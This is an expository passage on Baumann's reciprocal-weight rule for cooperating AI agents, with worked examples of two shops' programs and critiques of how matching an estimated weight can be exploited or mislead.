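A fixed weight exposes a client to exploitation, and a weight of zero gives up the gains from cooperating. Baumann proposes a weight that depends on the other agent. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values the two agents expect for themselves, agent 1 maximises

$$V_1 + \alpha V_2$$

and sets $\alpha$ equal to $\hat\beta$, its estimate of the weight that agent 2 puts on $V_1$. Earlier programs switched between one cooperative policy and one selfish policy. Baumann's rule allows for degrees of cooperation between them, and so generalises tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move.

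Two agents that match each other's weights exactly can get stuck at any common weight, including zero. Baumann therefore suggests that an agent set its weight slightly above its estimate of the other's, at $\alpha = \hat\beta + \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. If two such agents start at zero, estimate each other correctly and use an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, their weights pass 2/3 after seven adjustments, and the shops cooperate. Against an agent that stays selfish, such an agent's weight never rises above 0.1, so it gives up at most 10 cents for each dollar the other side gains.

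Estimating the other agent's weight is the hard part. Baumann suggests inferring it either from the other agent's actions, by assigning a probability to each possible weight and updating it after every move, or from the rewards one has received. He did not test the rule in experiments.

Matching another agent's estimated weight could fail in the advertising game. Suppose Ada's program considers every weight between 0 and 1 equally likely for Bo's program, which is in fact selfish and expects Ada's program to cooperate. Bo's program defects. It would do so at any weight below 2/3, so Ada's program lowers its estimate only to 1/3, the middle of the remaining range. It then adopts a weight of 1/3 itself, and at any weight above 1/4 its best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Ada pays for the advertising alone, and Bo's program defects again. Her program learns nothing new, because every weight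 below 2/3 still predicts defection. Ada could be exploited in this way every month.

Her program can escape by defecting for a month and making sure Bo's program expects it. An agent with a weight above 1/4 would then cooperate. If Bo's program still defects, her estimate falls to 1/8 and she defects from then on. A matching agent may therefore have to risk cooperating occasionally to find out what kind of agent it faces.

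Baumann also assumes, without proof, that raising an agent's weight lowers its own value and raises the total. But in a Stag Hunt, a higher weight can bring both agents to the better equilibrium, so the agent gains. In the example of the two delivery services, higher weights made a worse equilibrium possible. Baumann cites Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to support the weighted sum, but the theorem doesn't determine which weight an individual agent should use.

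Matching another agent's weight can be a mistake even when the estimate is correct. Suppose the owner of Bo's shop holds shares in Ada's shop, so Bo's program makes money for its owner by helping her. Ada's program correctly estimates a weight of 2/3 and adopts the same weight, although Ada has no shares in Bo's shop. Her program will then give away up to 67 cents of her money for each dollar that Bo's shop gains. To avoid this, it would need information about who owns what, as well as about how Bo's program behaves.
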